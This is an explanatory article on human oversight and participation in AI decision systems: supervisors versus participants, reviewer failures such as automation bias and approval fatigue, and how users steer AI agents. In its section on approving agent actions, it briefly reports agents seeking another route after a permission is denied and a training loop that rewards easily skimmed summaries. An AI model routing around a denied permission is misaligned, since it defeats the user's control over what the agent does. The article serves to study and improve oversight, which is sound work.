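# Human participation and human oversight in AI decision systems

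## What a human in the loop is: supervisor or participant

A human in the loop is a person who has a role in running an automated system, today usually an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The person may be a supervisor, who watches the system and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong, or a participant, who helps decide what it does and can change the result. Regulators, companies and researchers use the phrase for both roles, often without saying which they mean.

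Unemployment insurance in Colorado shows how many people a single AI-assisted decision can involve. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and a tool the researchers built for it. Someone who has lost a job files a claim explaining how and why it ended. A state caseworker, called an adjudicator, decides whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. The former employer may dispute the claim. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator sends out further questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The tool uses large language models (AI systems that generate text) to help with those questions. One component lists topics worth following up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on the night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. Another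 component then drafts questions, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to before finishing the questionnaire. The researchers tested the tool on real past cases in a closed environment.

Other people are also involved in that decision. State and federal quality teams check a random sample of determinations each quarter. The claimant, who is the subject of the decision, answers the questions and can appeal to an administrative law judge but never uses the tool. Earlier, the research team, working with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labor department, decided that the tool would draft questions and learn from past Colorado claims, starting in 2022 to avoid the unusual pandemic period. Most people would call the adjudicator the human in the loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) observes that hardly anyone uses the phrase for the subjects of decisions.

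Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states increasingly use AI to help run safety-net programmes, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. In Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a state spokesperson explains that AI-assisted tools flag discrepancies in food-aid cases and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. That assurance puts a human in the loop but leaves open how much time the staff have, what they can see, and how often they disagree with a flag.

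### Where the phrase comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, each of which had its own idea of what the human is there to do.

In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm. This idea comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller sends commands to a motor or a rudder, and the sensor measures the effect, so information and commands travel in a literal loop. Wilson and colleagues point to an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan in which an extended circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram such a machine from outside. Aviation researchers then worried about pilots who fell "out of the loop" because automation had taken over so much that they no longer knew what the aircraft was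 doing.

With autonomous weapons, the human in the loop has to authorise a consequential act before the machine carries it out. Whether someone did so can affect whether the use of force is lawful.

Machine learning gave the human the humbler role of teacher. In active learning, for example, the program selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. This is also a loop, since the labels improve the model and the improved model selects new examples, but nobody designed it to protect people from bad decisions.

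The three lineages now come together in AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction. When an agent stops to ask for permission to continue, the user who clicks "approve" has to both prevent harm and authorise the action, and the developer may use the click to train the next model.

Wilson and colleagues would rather not use the loop metaphor for decisions about people. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information but isn't expected to act on it, whereas a control loop exists to produce action. Talk of humans in loops blurs the two, so a caseworker who only sees a score can be mistaken for someone who controls it. They add that a benefits decision has no return path like the one in Sheridan's diagram. This is slightly overstated, because agencies do learn of bad outcomes through appeals and audits. But they learn slowly and outside the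 software, and the warning against confusing information with control still holds.

### In, on and over the loop

A common scheme sorts human roles by how closely the person follows each decision. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves every decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Terms vary, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows European Union guidelines from 2019, calls the person with ultimate authority the "human in command". It recommends on-the-loop supervision only for low-risk systems.

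*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override one, or alter the process itself. Suppose an agency's software drafts refusal letters. If each letter waits for a caseworker's approval, the caseworker is a gate. If the letters go out at midnight unless the caseworker objects, the caseworker is a switch, although the screen may look much the same in both cases.

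By this test, a caseworker who signs everything unread is still a gate, because nothing leaves the office without the signature. But no one is overseeing the system, so a mandatory signature does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. Oversight in this sense is a demanding form of being on the loop.

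A person can also oversee a system at different times. They may watch a live dashboard, or review logs later and correct the system's future behavior. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed review will become more common as systems grow more autonomous, because it scales better. The person may also set limits beforehand and revise them based on results, which comes close to being over the loop. For example, a driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of an emergency brake, even though no driver can override it in time once it activates.

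*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people, trains them, and expects them to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is meant to reduce risk, and it succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe. The paper distinguishes a task layer, where people work with the AI, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the task layer. In Colorado, the adjudicator who writes questions belongs to the task layer and the quarterly auditors belong to the oversight layer.

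### When the AI is in the loop

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that engineers use "human in the loop" for two opposite arrangements, which differ in who is in charge. In a human-in-the-loop system, as they use the term, the AI makes the decisions and a person corrects it. For example, someone can flag an unsuitable video, but the recommendation software weighs the flag against its own objective and picks what to show next. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the person decides and the AI supports them. For example, a doctor prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and the software warns about the diabetes. The doctor, who would be treating the patient even without the software, may change the prescription or keep it because the patient is in acute pain.

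The idea slightly predates the paper. In *AI in the Loop* (2022), a conference announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the bioengineer Russ Altman argued that human control should be the default and autonomous systems a rare exception. Natarajan and colleagues are less prescriptive. They think each arrangement has its place, but they worry that designers test one as if it were the other. Accuracy scores suit a system in which the AI is in control, but they are much less useful for testing one that assists a doctor. That test should measure the system's effect on the doctor's decisions and the patients' health.

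Colorado's tool is AI in the loop, since adjudicators decided claims before it existed and would continue to do so without it. But the label depends on how much of the process is considered. Natarajan and colleagues note that one arrangement can contain another. For example, an AI may be suited to lead the task of spotting drug interactions, within a diagnosis that a doctor should lead. The label can also change over time. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) describe decision authority moving towards AI agents as they become able to act, until people are involved only when risk, uncertainty or a policy triggers a request.

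A person who can correct a recommender that works well without them is "in the loop" as Natarajan and colleagues use the term, but "on the loop" as Baum and Laux use it. These labels are less informative than the answers to two questions: what happens if the person does nothing, and who prevails if the person and the software disagree.

### Participation and empowerment

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, includes projects based on decision influence, the power of a person's input to change what happens. A claimant can fill in a survey about a tool without changing anything, unlike an adjudicator who rewrites a draft question. To qualify, a project must have a documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about the problem to solve, the data, the model, the conditions of use or the oversight.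 User testing without such influence does not count. Evidence of participation should show that someone's input changed a decision, not just that a consultation took place.

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, adds that people's influence should be enforceable, for example through a right to pause one of the system's functions. Otherwise the organisation can record what people tell it and ignore them when their interests conflict with its own. Participation comes in degrees, but a process through which people cannot change anything is consultation rather than participation.

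The Colorado project has mixed results on this test. The research team shadowed adjudicators and found that many kept private banks of stock questions, which they copied, pasted and edited for each claim. Observing people at work is useful research, but it gives them no say. The team also designed the tool with agency staff, which counts as participation to the extent that a record ties the staff's proposals to changes in the tool. The test applies to single decisions as well as whole systems. A claimant's appeal has decision influence if a judge must reconsider the case and can reverse the decision.

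People are empowered when they can understand, choose and change more than they could before. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system, and asks instead whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Ji worries that an AI system can leave people with plenty of options while weakening their ability to judge those options or ask for different ones. The argument is philosophical and mostly about careers and life plans, but the criterion also applies to benefits. A claimant could win an appeal, and so have decision influence, without understanding any better how the agency reached its first decision. Another might receive a clear explanation but have no way to act on it.

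### What each role can see and change

Errors in AI-assisted decisions differ in scope. The smallest is a mistake about one person, as when a drafted questionnaire misses a claimant's passing remark that the workplace was unsafe. A faulty rule repeats a mistake across a whole class of people. Magesh and colleagues recount that a model Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. A wrong goal can be harder to spot than either, because the system may perform well by its own measure. Ji gives the example of using predicted cost in place of need. Someone makes that substitution before the first case arrives, so a reviewer who checks cases against predicted cost will not detect it.

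| | Oversight | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | People with an assigned, trained role | Users, frontline staff, affected people or their representatives |
| When | While the system runs, or in later audits | From the choice of goal onwards, or within a single decision |
| What they can change | An output, or whether the system keeps running; with wider authority, its design | An outcome, a rule or a design, as far as their decision influence reaches |
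| Whose interests they serve | The public's safety and rights, within the organisation's duties and limits | Their own, or those of the group they speak for |
| Errors they are best placed to notice | Wrong cases; faulty rules, if they see pooled results | Wrong goals; faulty rules that they meet in daily life; a mistake in their own case |

Some definitions of oversight include participation. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in American public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) find both a narrow definition, concerned with human involvement in each decision, and a broad one that includes the people affected from the planning stage onwards. They prefer the broad definition for benefits and want current recipients to have meaningful input into whether an agency adopts AI at all. This is sensible policy, but it makes the term less precise, since an agency could then claim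 to have oversight because it held a public meeting or because a clerk has an override button.

Oversight alone has several advantages. An assigned overseer knows the job is theirs, is trained for it, and can halt a process or correct an output before it does damage. A radiologist who spots an error in an AI-written report can fix it for that patient at once, without convening anybody. Everyone also knows whom to hold to account, which can become less clear when more people share the role. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse even between two designated overseers.

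One reason for participation is that other people know things the overseer does not. The claimant was there when the job ended, and the adjudicators knew which questions get useful answers and had them in their spreadsheets. These people can also have different interests from the overseer. The Colorado team hoped for more accurate, faster and more consistent decisions. Claimants presumably want those too, but they might give more weight to questions that an exhausted person can follow. An overseer whose job is to keep risk down has no particular reason to raise this, and may lack the authority to act on it. However, the people an agency invites may not be typical of those affected, and they may miss a single bad output on a busy afternoon.

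One person can hold both roles. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles rather than individuals. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool also catches its errors and reports patterns in them to those who can retrain it. Users of AI agents are in this position even if they did not choose it. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this arrangement, because people who run a process become familiar with it but lose critical distance. They also become prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Baum and Laux recommend screens that show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark, and a separate, higher-level overseer who reviews patterns across many cases. They concede that neither removes the tension. Colorado's quarterly audit is a version of the separate overseer. It samples finished determinations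 and can catch what the adjudicator was too close to the process to notice.

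## How review by a human supervisor works and where it fails

Suppose an AI system drafts a letter refusing someone unemployment benefits because they quit their job, but a note in the file says their employer had stopped paying wages. To correct the mistake, the reviewer assigned to check the letter must notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly that the refusal is an error, and have both the authority and the will to change it. If any of these is missing, the letter goes out as drafted.

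The chance of catching an error is therefore a product:

P(caught) = P(notices) × P(judges correctly, given noticing) × P(acts, given a correct judgment)

A hypothetical reviewer who notices 50% of errors, judges 80% of those correctly and acts on 75% of the correct judgments catches only 30% of all errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75). Steps that look tolerable individually can therefore give poor protection together, and the overall catch rate can never exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If this reviewer had complete freedom to overrule the system and acted on every correct judgment, the catch rate would rise only to 40%, while noticing 80% of errors would raise it to 48%.

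The formula leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce. Suppose the system gets 10 of every 100 letters wrong, and the reviewer fixes 3 of those but makes 5 of the 90 correct ones wrong. The agency then sends out 12 wrong letters instead of 10, so frequent overrides don't prove that the review is good.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

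- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
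- Fitting intentions are a genuine aim to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the other three and use them to do harm.

The conditions map roughly onto the steps of a review.

| Step | Conditions it mostly depends on | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Epistemic access, self-control | Automation bias, exhaustion, monotony, too little time |
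| Judging correctly | Epistemic access | Little expertise in the task; a first impression formed by the AI's answer |
| Acting | Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions | An override that doesn't work; conflicting duties; fear of having to explain |

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, adopts the same conditions and adds that organisations can reach effective oversight only by repeatedly evaluating and revising it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a medical commentary with a slightly different list: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Listing time as a separate condition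 is useful because managers can check it. However, the list has no counterpart to fitting intentions, so it does not address a reviewer who has plenty of time but does not care.

### Noticing

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the reviewer follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of London police, who judged three times as many live facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

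Sterz and colleagues point out that it makes sense for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system is nearly always right. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they can slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Improving the system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested what happens when an AI system gets worse. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, the researchers mismatched the audio and visual cues, and the physicians still did not reliably override the AI. Only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that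 the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

If the AI was wrong every time in the last block, physicians must have rejected many of its answers to score 58%. They caught individual errors, but most of them missed, or at least did not report, that the system had broken down. Outside the laboratory, a doctor who blames a wrong answer on bad luck will keep using the tool and won't warn anybody. Neely notes that the trial tested a single diagnostic skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the failure was far more abrupt than most failures in practice. A gradual decline, however, should be harder to notice.

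### Judging

A reviewer who suspects a problem still has to weigh their own opinion against the system's. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how well people do this with a risk score like those American courts use when deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. Their 554 participants were online workers. Each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, to the nearest 10%, how likely each was to be arrested again or miss court if released. Some participants also saw the score's estimate. All the defendants had in fact been released, so Green and Chen knew what had happened and could grade every answer:

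grade = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 40% for someone who did neither scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

In Green and Chen's study, online workers making predictions about defendants averaged 0.756 without a risk score and 0.786 with one, while the risk score alone averaged 0.807. The score helped, but people would have done better still by copying it. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. They also raised the score's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen acknowledge that judges might behave differently.

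*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports a second experiment that varied how people received the score. In it, 1,156 people did the same task and 732 predicted loan defaults. Green and Chen measured how much of the performance gap between unaided people and the score alone each version closed. Showing people the score closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for loans. Asking people for their own estimate first, then showing the score and letting them revise, closed 60% and 82%. This approach also sharply reduced the racial differences in how people used the score. Explaining the score brought no significant improvement. Telling people the true outcome after each case made them less accurate, apparently because they began to predict 0% or 100%.

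According to Neely, physicians in the heart-sound trial who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer performed no better overall than those who saw the answer first, although judging first had looked like a promising remedy. In the final block, those who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Green and Chen's score was more accurate than the people using it, and groups that copied it more often tended to do better. Judging first could therefore raise accuracy without making anyone better at spotting the score's mistakes, and people couldn't tell how accurate the score was under any version. The last block of the heart-sound trial, by contrast, rewarded people for rejecting bad advice. This still doesn't explain why judging first made things worse there, and with only 48 physicians, the difference may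 be partly due to chance.

A score can also change how people weigh the aims of a decision. A judge has to balance the risk of releasing a defendant against other aims, such as protecting the defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) examined whether risk scores shift this balance. Green's review of this and similar experiments reports that the scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk in simulated cases. A reviewer looking for wrong predictions would not catch this shift, because the predictions may be accurate.

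Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Working together also tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people and improve it where it wasn't. This is a problem for human review because organisations often buy an AI system precisely because it outperforms their staff. Explanations don't reliably help reviewers either. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased diagnostic tool lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points even though it explained its answers.

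### Acting

A reviewer may see an error and still let it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to keep an AI hiring tool fair while inviting only the best candidates to interview. If the manager can only correct unfairness by inviting people who look weaker on paper, the duty to invite the best candidates discourages the correction. Accountability can also discourage intervention. Reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may check more carefully, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may prefer to leave a doubtful output alone.

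American judges can overrule risk scores, and they do. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every decision about release before trial. Green and Chen recount that the score recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, then fell back towards its earlier level. Green considers overrides like these mostly harmful, because they keep more people in jail and studies find that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Not every override is a mistake, since a judge may have good reasons that the score doesn't account for. But the power to overrule a system does little good unless people use it in the right cases.

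### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents make review harder because they ask for it so often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts gave users too little information to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. These numbers don't measure how often review fails, since people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong.

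Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust. Denying a permission may not stop the agent either, because agents often look for another route. This is convenient if the user only wanted to protect one file, but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do.

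Developers have responded by cutting the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, produces 84% fewer prompts when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which cites the figure, warns that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The figure also doesn't measure whether users pay more attention to the prompts that remain. An "always allow" button also saves effort, but it widens what the agent may do in a way users may not notice. Interrupting people only for risky actions could reduce fatigue and improve security, though the same paper found no commercial product that did this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to repeated prompts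 was to have a second AI model, over which users had little or no control, review the agent's actions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage can outlast a tiring session, because overseeing automated work erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate a task get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning answers, so their skills fade, and newcomers may never develop them. In 1983, the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads fluently, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that users scrutinise even less.

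This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of automation or from developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise while the work is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

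*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) offers more direct evidence, drawn from Spatola's own research. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the direct-answer systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no effect sizes, so the size of the problem remains unclear. Its findings do suggest that a direct-answer system could look good in a short trial because the harm appears later.

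### Who takes the blame

Many policies still rely on human reviewers. Green surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and the manuals of two controversial American risk-scoring tools, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, but an agency can get around the restriction by adding a nominal human reviewer. Others require that staff keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can increase their trust in bad advice, and automation bias can persist even after training and explicit instructions to check.

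He also argues that such policies do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe and moving responsibility from the officials who chose it to the frontline staff who use it. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, and relied on their discretion to deal with its possible errors and biases. If judges cannot reliably recognise those errors, this safeguard is weaker than it appears.

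The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Dovetail explains that a person with little real power over an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. A caseworker with 15 seconds per file and no working override could be held responsible for an error that started with the software or with the manager who set the workload.

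Sterz and colleagues hold that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By this standard, it is unjust to hold powerless reviewers responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) finds a similar pattern in how overseers see themselves. After a simulated drone crash, participants who had lacked a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a choice. An organisation that puts powerless people in charge of review may therefore get reviewers who feel less involved, even though its records name them as responsible.

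Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that mentions a human to present an AI system in the best possible light, much as "greenwashing" does for a company's environmental record. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. If the person has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. The term shouldn't be applied to every brief assurance, since one like Michigan's about its food-aid staff may be accurate, if limited.

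### When review works, and how to improve it

Review sometimes catches errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate. Staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. One plausible reason is that they had other information about the families and could form an opinion without relying on the score.

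Another approach narrows the reviewer's job. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The system acts alone when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. On some tasks, people and AI together made more accurate decisions when the person had to choose from the set. However, nobody reviews the single-answer cases, and a person restricted to the set cannot supply a correct answer that the system left out.

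Limiting the workload should help people notice errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops examined how people experienced the work and what kind of screen would support it, so they don't establish which approach catches the most errors.

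Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and not assigning review to anyone who benefits when an output is approved. They base these recommendations on research on fatigue and skill, but do not test them on people who oversee agents. Evidence on training is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at recognising errors if they meet some during training, whereas Green found that instructions to verify a system did not eliminate automation bias. People may learn more from practising on real errors than from being told to check for them.

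Reviewers can also get independent information from colleagues. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that an AI answer that looks certain may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice, and that good oversight depends on those conversations. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies a weakness in giving each reviewer a separate queue and measuring only how fast they clear it.

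Organisations can also look for problems that individual reviewers cannot see. Neely reports that the heart-sound researchers favour monitoring patterns across thousands of decisions, and suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. If the algorithm needed frequent overrides to be safe, the agency would have to improve it or stop using it. Green does not call for a general ban. In his first experiment with Chen, the people who had no risk score made the least accurate predictions, which suggests one reason for caution about a ban.

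## How users steer an AI system and change its output

A user works with an AI system for their own purpose or job, and can shape its work much earlier than a reviewer, who usually sees it once it is finished. Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an AI agent to arrange a training day for 25 volunteers. She can influence the result at five points.

| What she can shape | In this task | What happens if she doesn't |
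|---|---|---|
| The goal | A day everyone can attend, even if it costs more | The agent does the wrong job well |
| The plan | Check wheelchair access before comparing prices | Suitable halls drop out early and she never sees them |
| The facts | Two volunteers use wheelchairs; the trainer can't come on Fridays | The agent guesses |
| The output | Reword the invitation | A mistake reaches the volunteers |
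| The division of work | The agent may email halls but not pay a deposit | The agent commits money the charity can't get back |

These are forms of participation only if the agent acts on what she tells it.

### Planning with an agent

Suppose the agent works alone and stops only to ask for approval. It finds halls within five miles and keeps the five cheapest. It then asks whether to email them, whether to reserve a Saturday in March at the first one to reply, and whether to pay a £150 deposit. Each request is reasonable, so the manager approves all three. The hall turns out to have a flight of steps at the entrance. The problem arose because the agent chose halls by price alone, which it did before its first request and never mentioned. The manager could have refused to pay the deposit, but that alone wouldn't have told the agent what to look for instead.

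Now suppose the agent shows her its plan before it starts. She adds wheelchair access, rules out Fridays and says she will handle the deposit herself. Her edits take a minute and change every later step, and she has nothing to undo because the agent hasn't contacted anyone yet. Reading the plan can also remind her of facts she wouldn't have thought to mention, because she can see what the agent is about to leave out.

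Joint planning doesn't remove the need for approval. The agent may discover that no accessible hall is free in March, and someone then has to choose between a later month and a longer journey. A plan that reads well is also easy to approve without checking it properly, especially for someone who has never organised a training day. A sensible compromise is for the agent to check with the user when one of the plan's assumptions fails, or before it does something hard to reverse. This should reduce approval fatigue, because the user would see far fewer prompts than with step-by-step approval.

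People seem to like it when a system consults them. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a "virtual co-host" meant to help everyone take part in video meetings. The software watched for a problem, asked the people involved about it, and only then stepped in. Sixty-eight people met in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host. Participants preferred this approach to fully automatic intervention and said the questions gave them a sense of agency. Groups with the co-host also rated their meetings more highly. However, hosts and people who talked too much explained away its criticism, so the feedback didn't work. The good ratings are therefore weak evidence that the co-host changed anyone's behaviour.

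### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

Many people stop using an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control would overcome it. In their first experiment, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test, based on nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model using the same facts was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5.

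Among participants who had to choose between their own estimates and the model's unchanged estimates, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could shift each of the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 estimates. A fourth group saw all the model's estimates and could use them however they liked. All three groups with some control made smaller errors than the group with none.

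The amount of control hardly mattered in a second experiment, with 816 people online. Of those who couldn't change the model's estimates, 47% chose to use it, compared with 68%, 71% and 71% of those who could shift them by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles. People who chose the model used about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed, moving its estimates by 1.3, 2.6 and 5 percentiles on average. All three groups with control were again more accurate than the group without it.

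The gain came from getting people to use the model, and very little of it from their corrections. A rough calculation illustrates this with figures from a later experiment, which Dietvorst and colleagues reported in an earlier draft of the paper. People who relied on themselves were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, those who used the model unchanged by 18.2, and those who could shift it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. Combining these errors with the shares who chose the model in the first experiment gives:

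average error without control = 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 ≈ 22.5

average error with limited control = 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 ≈ 19.5

If everyone had used the model unchanged, the average error would have been 18.2, slightly lower than with limited control. This calculation assumes that people who reject the model make equally accurate forecasts in both groups, which may not be true. But it suggests that limited control made people more willing to use the model and did little to improve its forecasts.

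The later experiment also found that participants could be more satisfied without being more accurate. In the first of two rounds, some of the 818 participants had to use the model unchanged, while others could adjust it within limits or freely. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied, and limiting their adjustments made no clear difference. When participants learned how far off their forecasts had been, only those who couldn't adjust the model became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been at least as accurate as the others'. Being able to adjust the model in the first round also made participants more willing to use it unchanged in the second. 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

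More freedom to adjust the model could make forecasts worse. In the second round, people who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those whose adjustments were limited. In another experiment in the draft, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people overrule 10 of the model's 20 estimates raised the model's use from 47% to 77%, but accuracy didn't improve. Some people who chose the model made large changes to it, and those who rejected it did especially badly.

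The main result has held up in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it. When they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% did. Average errors were 128 bicycles without control, 110 with limited control and 100 with full freedom. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so this study doesn't settle whether limits on control help.

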